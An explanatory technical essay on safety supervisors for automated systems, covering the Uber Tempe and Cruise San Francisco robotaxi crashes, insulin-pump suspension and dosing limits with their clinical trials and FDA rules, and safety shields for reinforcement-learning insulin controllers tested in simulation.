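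The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the design raised the impact speed. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to respond, it would have reached that point at about 14 mph instead of 39. The woman would also have had a little longer to walk clear.

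Removing only the one-second wait would have helped much less. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The XC90 comes with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which can detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command took priority if both systems commanded braking.

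Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

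The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. Volvo's system had its own way of detecting the hazard and the authority to brake hard, which are what a supervisor needs most. The two systems did conflict, but the conflict was not very difficult to fix. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, and the Volvo system then stayed on.

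### The operator as the last resort

With Volvo's system off and Uber's restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

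The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

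Uber had good reason to expect inattention from its operators. It had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, and in autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two to one. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

People are poor at monitoring automation, and the NTSB notes that they get worse at it as the automation fails less often. An operator therefore becomes a less reliable fallback as the learned controller improves. A one-second wait with no alert also does little for an operator who isn't already watching, because drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

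### What false alarms cost

Uber withheld braking because it worried its software would detect emergencies that did not exist. Needless hard braking can cause a crash. If a car makes a needless emergency stop, a driver following one second behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, even if both cars brake equally hard. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms.

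Real emergencies are also rare. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the software had raised a false alarm on one trip in ten, cars that braked at every alarm would have made about 5,000 needless emergency stops. Engineers facing that many needless stops will be tempted to weaken the supervisor.

But the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that braking would then prevent, and c the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

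pH > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (H + c)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds about 0.1%. A needless stop is worse when another vehicle is close behind, so the threshold rises, but the car's rear-facing sensors can detect that vehicle.

The car could also have braked partially. Braking at 3.5 m/s² during the one-second check would have reduced its speed by about 8 mph, and a false alarm would have caused only an uncomfortable jolt. The developers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system also worried about nuisance interventions, so they delayed the pull-up as long as they safely could. Uber's software, by contrast, waited until the collision was unavoidable within its braking limits, and then did not brake hard because the collision was unavoidable.

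### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it took into account that people might cross outside crosswalks. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

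Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through its newer software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also found no increase in false alarms after removing the wait. However, that finding applies only to speeds up to 25 mph, where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres. At 45 mph it needs 29 metres, so the software must start braking while the hazard is farther away and harder to identify.

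Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its requirements for other companies. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and members of its task force told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The NTSB recommended that Arizona review each company's plans for managing risk before allowing tests, and that NHTSA make companies' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

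### San Francisco: a front impact mistaken for a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side as a traffic light turned green. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services. Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied and did not assess the company's safety systems as a whole.

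The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had commanded the brakes the moment she landed, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Braking earlier might have made the impact less severe. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the woman, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide or that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

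The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it used could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software's estimate of her position was wrong, so it classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a front impact with a person, but its response to this supposed side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

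The car was already in the outermost lane, so even that response should not have required it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software still triggered a pullover. Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor.

Cruise's collision software was wrong about where the person was. Unlike in Tempe, the object's label did not matter. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, so it was already applying its rules for people.

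Some of the car's data contradicted its conclusion. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Her body also interfered with the left rear wheel, which rotated differently from the others. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the car registered this mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped immediately. The software never recognized that someone was under the car. According to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in the same filing, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that if the fault had not stopped the car, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

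### Choosing between stopping and pulling over

A fallback action is safe only from states in which its assumptions hold, although engineers usually treat it as the trusted part of a supervisor. Pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly estimated its position in the road and nobody is in front of it or underneath it. Remaining stopped requires much less information, which matters most after a collision, when a person may be too close for the sensors to detect and the tracking data may be wrong. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

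Cruise had reason to program its cars to pull over, because a stopped car can also do harm. Smart Cities Dive reports that people had complained about stranded Cruise taxis almost from the start of the service, and that the taxis had been accused of interfering with emergency vehicles. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing needs to move even if its sensors are working badly.

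When a Cruise car malfunctioned, its fallback depended on how serious the fault was. After a tolerable fault, the car could return to its depot. After a more serious one, it pulled over, and if its main driving functions failed completely, it stopped in its lane. This order makes sense because the car attempts less as its abilities decline. The response to a collision also depended on severity, but the software estimated severity from tracking data that the collision had made unreliable.

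After a car hits something that may be a person, a safer default is to stay still until there is evidence that moving is safe. Staying still unnecessarily will usually block a lane for a few minutes, while moving too soon may drag someone. The default needs exceptions for places such as railway crossings, and a remote assistant could authorise a move if they can see around and beneath the car. In the San Francisco crash, remote staff gave their input only after the car had come to its final stop, according to Cruise's notes of a later meeting with regulators.

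### How Cruise and its regulators responded

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". A month later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, with an update that would have kept the car stationary in the same circumstances.

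By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits (on 24 October), and Cruise had paused all driverless operations. The department cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement at their 3 October meeting. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that meeting. Cruise staff tried to play the full video there, but connection problems probably disrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024) notes that the firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

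The omission removed the most important safety evidence, because the fault in Cruise's fallback showed only in what the car did after the first impact. A regulator who knew only about that impact would see a crash that the Nissan had caused and that a human driver could hardly have avoided.

The department required an analysis of the cause and proof that Cruise had tested its changes before it would consider restoring the permits. The Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for withholding information, and Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and report more data on collisions and the stops its cars make as a fallback. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in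 December 2024.

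## Insulin pumps in use: limits that act before glucose falls

Stopping usually makes a car safe, but the insulin a pump has already delivered keeps lowering the wearer's glucose for hours after the pump stops. A supervisor for a pump is therefore most useful before the pump delivers a dose.

People with type 1 diabetes have lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. An automated system partly replaces those cells. A sensor under the skin reports a glucose level every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a small tube. Some of the insulin is "basal", a slow trickle that offsets the glucose the liver releases. The rest comes in larger single doses, called boluses, to cover meals or correct a high reading. Control-IQ, the main system in this section, calculates doses from a mathematical model,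 but researchers have since applied similar limits to learned controllers, as the next section describes.

The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. A level below 70 is low, and one below 54 is dangerous because the wearer may become confused or pass out. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* notes that low glucose lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, and that an unconscious person can't respond to an alarm. High glucose does most of its damage over years. But someone who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, so a pump that stays off is also dangerous.

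### Why stopping the pump is a weak brake

Even rapid-acting insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect, according to Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. A pump can withhold future insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. It also has little to withhold, because a typical basal rate is 1 unit an hour, while a large meal may call for 15 units at once.

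Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL. A meal bolus that is 3 units too large will eventually lower it by an extra 150 mg/dL. Suspending the pump for two hours withholds 2 units of basal insulin, which offsets only 100 mg/dL of that drop, and much of that effect comes after glucose is already low.

Active insulin, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act, plays the same role here as speed did for the car approaching the wall. If G is the glucose level, S the fall per unit and I the active insulin beyond basal needs, a rough safe set is

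G − S × I ≥ 70

Someone at 150 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin still active is within the target range but on course for 50 mg/dL. A supervisor that checked only the current glucose reading would not detect the problem.

The sensor's reading also lags behind the true glucose level. Bequette and colleagues put the sensor's lag at 5 to 10 minutes, with another 5 to 10 from filtering and other processing. If glucose is falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute, the true level may be between 46 and 58 mg/dL when the display shows 70.

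Exercise and meals affect glucose, and the pump measures neither. In one of Bequette and colleagues' trials, a participant exercised at three o'clock on two consecutive days with similar amounts of active insulin. On the first day the participant's glucose fell so low that staff had to give carbohydrates, and on the second the exercise had minimal effect. A useful disturbance bound is hard to set when the effect of exercise varies this much, because a supervisor designed for the worst exercise after every dose would allow so little insulin that the wearer's glucose would be high all day.

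Wearers can tell the system about some of these events. The Omnipod 5 pump has an exercise setting that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial systems also rely on the wearer to announce meals. The experimental algorithms it reviewed typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect an unannounced meal. Their median precision was 93%, meaning that about 7 in 100 detected meals never happened, and the lower limit has to guard against insulin given for those meals.

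### From a maximum dose to a prediction

The crudest limit is a maximum dose. It catches gross errors, such as an extra digit, but it has to be high enough to cover a large meal. A cap of 15 units would therefore allow a mistaken 15-unit dose at bedtime. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that is several times the dose needed to cause unconsciousness.

A pump can also suspend insulin when the glucose reading is already low. The first commercial pump to do this, Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, stopped delivery for up to two hours if the wearer didn't respond to a low-glucose alarm. Stopping insulin then makes the low less severe but doesn't prevent it, because the insulin that caused it is already in the body.

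Predictive suspension starts earlier. Tandem Diabetes Care's Basal-IQ software checks sensor readings every five minutes. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it suspends insulin if the reading is below 70 mg/dL or if it predicts a level below 80 mg/dL in 30 minutes. It resumes insulin when the reading starts to rise or the prediction is back above 80.

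The table shows how this might go, assuming for simplicity that the prediction extends the latest change in a straight line.

| Time | Reading | Change over five minutes | Prediction for 30 minutes ahead | Basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 112 | −6 | 76 | Suspend |
| 5 min | 107 | −5 | 77 | Stay suspended |
| 10 min | 103 | −4 | 79 | Stay suspended |
| 15 min | 100 | −3 | 82 | Resume |

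If glucose had kept falling by 6 mg/dL every five minutes, a pump that waited for a low reading would have suspended at least 35 minutes later than Basal-IQ. At a typical basal rate, the suspension in the table withholds only a quarter of a unit of insulin, which would have lowered glucose by about 12 mg/dL over the following hours. It also can't have slowed the fall within 15 minutes. Predictive suspension works by making many small, early reductions in insulin, many of which will turn out to have been unnecessary.

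Basal-IQ also resumes insulin once it has been off for a total of two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period, even if the glucose reading is still low. A fallback action such as suspending insulin needs its own limit, because the sensor may be wrong and nobody can go without insulin indefinitely.

Suspension thresholds vary between pumps. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G suspends insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of a low limit the wearer has set and is predicted to come within about 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. Reducing insulin gradually would be gentler than switching it on and off, but *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a 2019 review, found that the commercial algorithms it covered could only switch it on and off, and that they predicted glucose from sensor readings alone. Taking account of insulin, meals and activity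 can improve the predictions considerably.

### Subtracting the insulin still active

Suppose the wearer's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit lowers glucose by 50. The correction is

(220 − 120) / 50 = 2 units

If 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active, they will lower glucose by 1.5 × 50 = 75 mg/dL, so the pump should give only 0.5 units more. If it ignores them and gives the full 2 units, 3.5 units will be active and glucose will fall toward 220 − 3.5 × 50 = 45 mg/dL. Each dose could have been correct when the wearer or the algorithm chose it, but their combined effect causes the low. Diabetes clinicians call this overlap "insulin stacking".

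The pump can't measure active insulin, so it estimates the amount from the times and sizes of past doses and an assumed curve for how quickly insulin acts. With a straight-line curve lasting four hours, 4 units given two and a half hours ago leave 1.5 units active. If someone sets the duration to three hours by mistake, the pump counts only 0.67 units as active and gives 1.33 units instead of 0.5, and glucose falls to about 78. The pump can also be wrong about how far each unit lowers glucose. If exercise has raised that figure from 50 to 75, even the 0.5-unit dose takes glucose down to 70.

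A supervisor can use the same arithmetic to limit a more complicated controller. It sets a ceiling on active insulin, and if a requested dose would exceed that ceiling, the pump delivers only the part that fits. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) builds on a supervisor of this kind, called SAFE (safety auxiliary feedback element). A fixed ceiling works badly because a person who has just eaten needs far more active insulin than one who is fasting. The method therefore changes the ceiling in real time, with separate strategies for fasting and for the hours after a meal. This makes the supervisor more useful, but its limit now depends on knowing whether the wearer has eaten.

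### The safety module in Control-IQ

Control-IQ, also made by Tandem, is based on research at the University of Virginia. It raises and lowers basal insulin, gives correction boluses automatically and aims for a lower glucose level towards morning. Boris Kovatchev, who led the university's work, said in UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* that it also has "a special safety module dedicated to prevention of hypoglycemia" (low glucose).

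*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* explains why engineers build the system from independent modules, one of which might prevent low glucose while another handles corrections after meals. If a component fails, the system loses only some of its functions. Engineers can also put critical functions in more than one module.

Kovatchev holds a patent on preventing low glucose by assessing the risk and smoothly reducing insulin. This suggests that the safety module reduces insulin gradually rather than just switching it off, although the product may not work as the patent describes. The module's independence has the same weakness as that of Waymo's validation layer. The module and the dosing algorithm both rely on Control-IQ's one glucose sensor, so a false reading affects both.

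### The six-month trial

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ in a randomized trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, at seven American university centres. For six months, 112 of them used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor and a pump that did not adjust insulin automatically. Everyone finished the trial. The table gives the average share of time at each glucose level.

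| Glucose level | Control-IQ group, before | Control-IQ group, during trial | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, during trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 61% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 3.58% | 1.58% | 2.84% | 2.25% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.90% | 0.29% | 0.56% | 0.35% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, Control-IQ increased time in the target range by 2.6 hours a day, almost entirely by reducing time above 180. Time below 70 fell by 13 minutes a day, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the comparison group's total of about half an hour.

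The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of those 13 minutes was due to the safety module. The comparison pumps also lacked predictive suspension, and a much simpler device with that feature might have done as well.

Nobody in either group had a severe low, defined as one in which the person needed help because of altered consciousness. In the year before the trial, 6 of the 112 people in the Control-IQ group had at least one. At that rate, about three people would have one in six months, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. This is encouraging, but severe lows are too rare for a trial of this size to measure well.

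The one case of ketoacidosis occurred in the Control-IQ group after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, a problem that software limits on doses cannot fix.

### What suspension achieves by itself

A follow-up trial came much closer to isolating the effect of suspending insulin. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) randomly assigned 109 of the people who had been using Control-IQ either to keep it (54) or to switch to Basal-IQ (55) for 13 weeks. Both groups used the same model of pump and sensor, so only the software differed. Basal-IQ is close to a pure supervisor because it can only suspend and resume insulin, while the wearer and the preset basal rate determine the dose.

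The Control-IQ group spent 1.75% of the time below 70 mg/dL and the Basal-IQ group 1.84%. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 3 minutes a day less with Control-IQ to about 6 minutes a day more. Time in the target range differed much more, at 67.6% with Control-IQ and 60.4% with Basal-IQ.

So a few rules about when to suspend insulin seem to protect against lows about as well as the full system does, and the rest of Control-IQ mainly reduces highs. The result also suggests that Control-IQ's limits work, because the extra insulin it gives when glucose is high could easily have caused more lows. A software fault, described below, left 50 of the 54 people in the Control-IQ group without automated control for about four of the 13 weeks, so the comparison may understate what Control-IQ does when it is working.

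Unlike the two trials above, *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared suspension with no suspension. Its 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, spent three weeks with Basal-IQ and three with an ordinary pump and sensor, and they had low glucose less often with Basal-IQ. Since each person used both, differences between people can't explain the result.

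Later evidence on Control-IQ is consistent with earlier results for high glucose but less clear for lows. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 pooled analysis of seven randomized trials, found a gain of nearly 12 percentage points in time in range but no significant reduction in daytime lows. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, about 1% of readings from more than 9,000 users over a year were below 70 mg/dL.

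These figures are all averages, but the limit is supposed to hold at every moment. A person who spends 1% of a month below 70 mg/dL is there for about seven hours. That may do little harm if it is spread over dozens of shallow dips, but it could cause a seizure if it comes as two lows of three and a half hours each. The six-month trial did count episodes with at least 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL. The median was 0.4 a week with Control-IQ and 0.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

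No pump on the market enforces a minimum of 70 mg/dL as strictly as the cruise governor enforced its headway. Basal-IQ suspends insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL, so that most errors still leave glucose above 54 mg/dL. The lower limit is in effect a series of margins, and wearers routinely cross the first.

### What American regulators require

FDA authorized Control-IQ in December 2019 and created a new category for it, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". Software in this category calculates doses and can work with sensors and pumps from different companies. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the rules for the category.

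FDA's requirements set no maximum dose and no glucose level at which a pump must suspend insulin delivery. The manufacturer has to identify the hazards, show that its design controls each one, and validate those controls in the final product. It must also supply clinical data that FDA considers appropriate. Developers choose the values themselves, as they do under the IEEE standard for self-driving cars, but FDA reviews each company's choices before the product goes on sale.

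Leaving numbers out of the rules makes sense for insulin, because a dose that covers one adult's lunch could kill a small child. Any universal maximum would be too high for some people or too low for others. However, an outsider can't tell from the rules what limits a particular pump enforces.

Under the rules, the software may take readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that FDA has authorized under their own device categories, unless FDA approves an alternative. The software must keep therapy safe when a connection drops and operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. It must also record commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

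After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump delivers no more than the preset basal rate, according to a product summary on the website of Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy. This is a reasonable compromise, because stopping insulin would risk ketoacidosis and continuing to adjust doses without readings would risk low glucose. However, the preset rate is safe only if it matches the wearer's insulin needs that day.

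FDA also lets a company sell the supervisor separately. FDA's *Product Classification* has a code for software that only suspends and resumes insulin, and FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's predictive suspension as a software-only device with no user interface. When Tandem applied to sell Basal-IQ in this form, FDA required no new clinical trial because the algorithm was identical to one it had already approved. The earlier trial had used an older sensor, but for newer sensors FDA accepted an analysis of the software's input requirements. Tandem could therefore reuse its evidence, as engineers hope to do with a separate supervisor, but the argument holds only if the new sensor performs as specified.

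### False lows and a software fault

Sometimes a sensor fault makes the supervisor's own action the first step in an accident. If a sleeping person rolls onto the sensor, the pressure can make its readings fall steeply although glucose has not changed. The pump suspends insulin, and glucose begins to rise. When the person rolls off, the readings climb quickly to the true level. Bequette and colleagues warn that an algorithm could mistake this climb for a meal and give too much insulin, causing a real low.

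Limits on active insulin would reduce the size of that dose, and the two-hour limit on suspension would restrict the earlier rise, but neither corrects the sensor reading. Bequette and colleagues describe a detector that flags falls too fast to be physiologically plausible, and report that it detected 88% of these events over 1,125 nights. If the detector wrongly dismisses a real fall as pressure on the sensor, however, the pump may keep delivering insulin when stopping is most important.

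The software that enforces the limits can also be faulty. In March 2019, during the Control-IQ trials, researchers found an error that in some circumstances stopped insulin for up to several hours or delivered a mistaken bolus when insulin restarted. In the six-month trial, 33 people went without automated control for up to four weeks while waiting for corrected software. Brown and colleagues report no serious harm from the error. A sleeper's weight on the sensor can cause much the same sequence of a long interruption and then an unwanted dose, but the software error could occur even when the sensor was working perfectly.

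## Learned insulin controllers tested behind a safety layer

Control-IQ calculates doses from equations that engineers wrote. A controller that learned from data might find better doses for a particular person, but learning by trial and error on people would mean giving them wrong doses. Researchers have therefore tested these controllers mostly on virtual patients, equations that simulate how a person's glucose responds to food and insulin. The best human evidence for a learned controller comes from one that did not learn by trial and error.

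### A neural network that copies an existing algorithm

The neural-net artificial pancreas comes from the University of Virginia, where Control-IQ also originated. Its developers trained a neural network to give the same doses as an existing algorithm when given the same inputs. The training did not involve experimenting on patients or rewarding the network for good glucose levels.

In a supervised crossover trial, 15 adults used both the network and the original algorithm. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The network needed about one-sixth as much computation as the original, which is useful in a small battery-powered device.

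Imitation makes a network easier to check, because engineers can give it and the original controller the same inputs and compare the doses. But like the network that imitated the assembly-line governor, it can still be wrong in a rare case, and a trial with a few supervised volunteers is unlikely to include that case. An imitator also cannot discover better doses than the original gives. Learning by trial and error might find them, so researchers keep testing it in simulation.

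### Controllers that met their limits on one patient only

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a controller trained on one virtual patient treats another. They compared eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. All eight use an average-cost constraint, so they may exceed the safety limit at some moments, even in training.

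Every five minutes, the controller can recommend an insulin bolus, an amount of carbohydrate to eat, or both. Basal insulin is fixed. The controller receives 14 quantities, including the sensor reading, the active insulin from earlier boluses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The meal information makes its task easier than that of a controller that has to detect meals.

The simulator also enforces its own limits, even on the "unshielded" controllers in the study. It rejects any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, requires a gap between boluses, and allows no more than eight a day.

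Kwon and colleagues trained separate controllers for children, adolescents and adults, and for three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each controller trained on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, equivalent to about 48 years of treatment. They then tested each controller for seven simulated days on nine other patients.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in the target range 83% to 89% of the time, but kept new patients there only 74% to 78% of the time. Each algorithm's drop was between 8 and 13 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so it had failed to learn the task.

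This is distribution shift, and it can harm patients. Suppose a controller trains on someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. It learns that 2 units bring a reading of 200 mg/dL down to 100. In someone whose glucose falls by 75 mg/dL per unit, the same dose brings it down to 50, which is dangerously low. The controller can't observe this difference in sensitivity directly, and it never trained on the second person.

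Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because real patient data are scarce, and this makes for a severe test. Training on a varied group would probably narrow the gap, but some gap would remain because a manufacturer could never train on everyone who will wear its pump.

### Predicting glucose two hours ahead

To protect the new patients without retraining the controllers, Kwon and colleagues added a supervisor they call a predictive shield. It needs a forecast of how each possible action would affect the individual patient's glucose.

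The forecast comes from a neural network that learns several patterns of glucose change instead of one. Given the recent history of glucose, insulin and food, each pattern produces its own prediction for the next two hours. The predictor then works out which mixture of patterns best fits the patient. If G holds the patterns' predictions for past periods and y holds the changes in glucose that actually followed, it chooses the weights w that minimise

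‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the mixture fits the patient's past data, and the second discourages extreme weights. Suppose one pattern predicts a fall of 40 mg/dL and another a fall of 80. If this patient's past falls have been about halfway between the two patterns, the weights will be about equal and the forecast will be a fall of about 60. The calculation is quick and doesn't change the network, so the predictor can adjust to a new patient without further training.

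In the main accuracy test, the predictor's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, lower than that of two other neural networks. In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues report much larger errors on an unseen test set, broken down by age and condition. The average was 13 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. For type 2 it ranged from 8 to 20. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 1% to 10% compared with using the same weights for everyone with that type of diabetes.

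### What the shield does at each step

The shield has three main rules.

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it calls for rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is at least 80, it takes the boluses that the controller rates most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.
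3. If it finds no danger, it leaves the controller's choice alone.

An appendix adds a cap that discourages all but the two lowest bolus levels when glucose is between 70 and 180.

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a simpler rule-based shield that makes no forecasts. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and forces rescue carbohydrate. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a correction bolus if less than 2 units of insulin are still active.

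### Large gains, and the lows that remained

The predictive shield increased time in range most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, by 14 percentage points to 93% for the PPO-Lag algorithm and by 13.5 points to 95% for CPO. These are the gains of "13-14%" in the paper's abstract. In type 1 diabetes, the gains were 8 points for PPO-Lag and 5 for CPO, and in type 2 without a pump they were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

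The table gives the detailed type 1 results. The event rates are percentages, but they and time in range do not add up to 100, so the rates are not simply shares of the day.

| Controller and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, rule-based shield | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
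| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based shield | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictive shield is better overall, and it clearly did better on time in range. But the rule-based shield was better at enforcing a lower limit of 70 mg/dL, leaving fewer lows with all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. Similarly, Basal-IQ's simple rules prevented lows about as well as Control-IQ did.

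The rule-based shield also had disadvantages that a real pump's suspension rules lack. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, causes a low, and triggers carbohydrate intake that sends glucose back up. Basal-IQ never forces a bolus and cannot give carbohydrate. The simulated shield also allowed the same 2 units of active insulin for a 24-kilogram child as for a 111-kilogram adult. Scaling the shield's numbers to each patient might remove many of the highs, so the comparison doesn't show that simple rules must perform badly.

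No shield made up for a controller that had failed to learn. Even with the predictive shield, PCPO kept patients' glucose in range less than half the time, because the shield can only choose among the actions the controller proposes. With the other seven algorithms, the predictive shield triggered on 28% to 34% of decisions, so much of the control came from the shield.

The predictive shield's forecasts take time to compute. A set of test runs took about 10 seconds without a shield, about half a minute with the rule-based shield, and between 5 and 8 minutes with the predictive one. A server can easily make a decision every five minutes, but a pump has a much less powerful processor.

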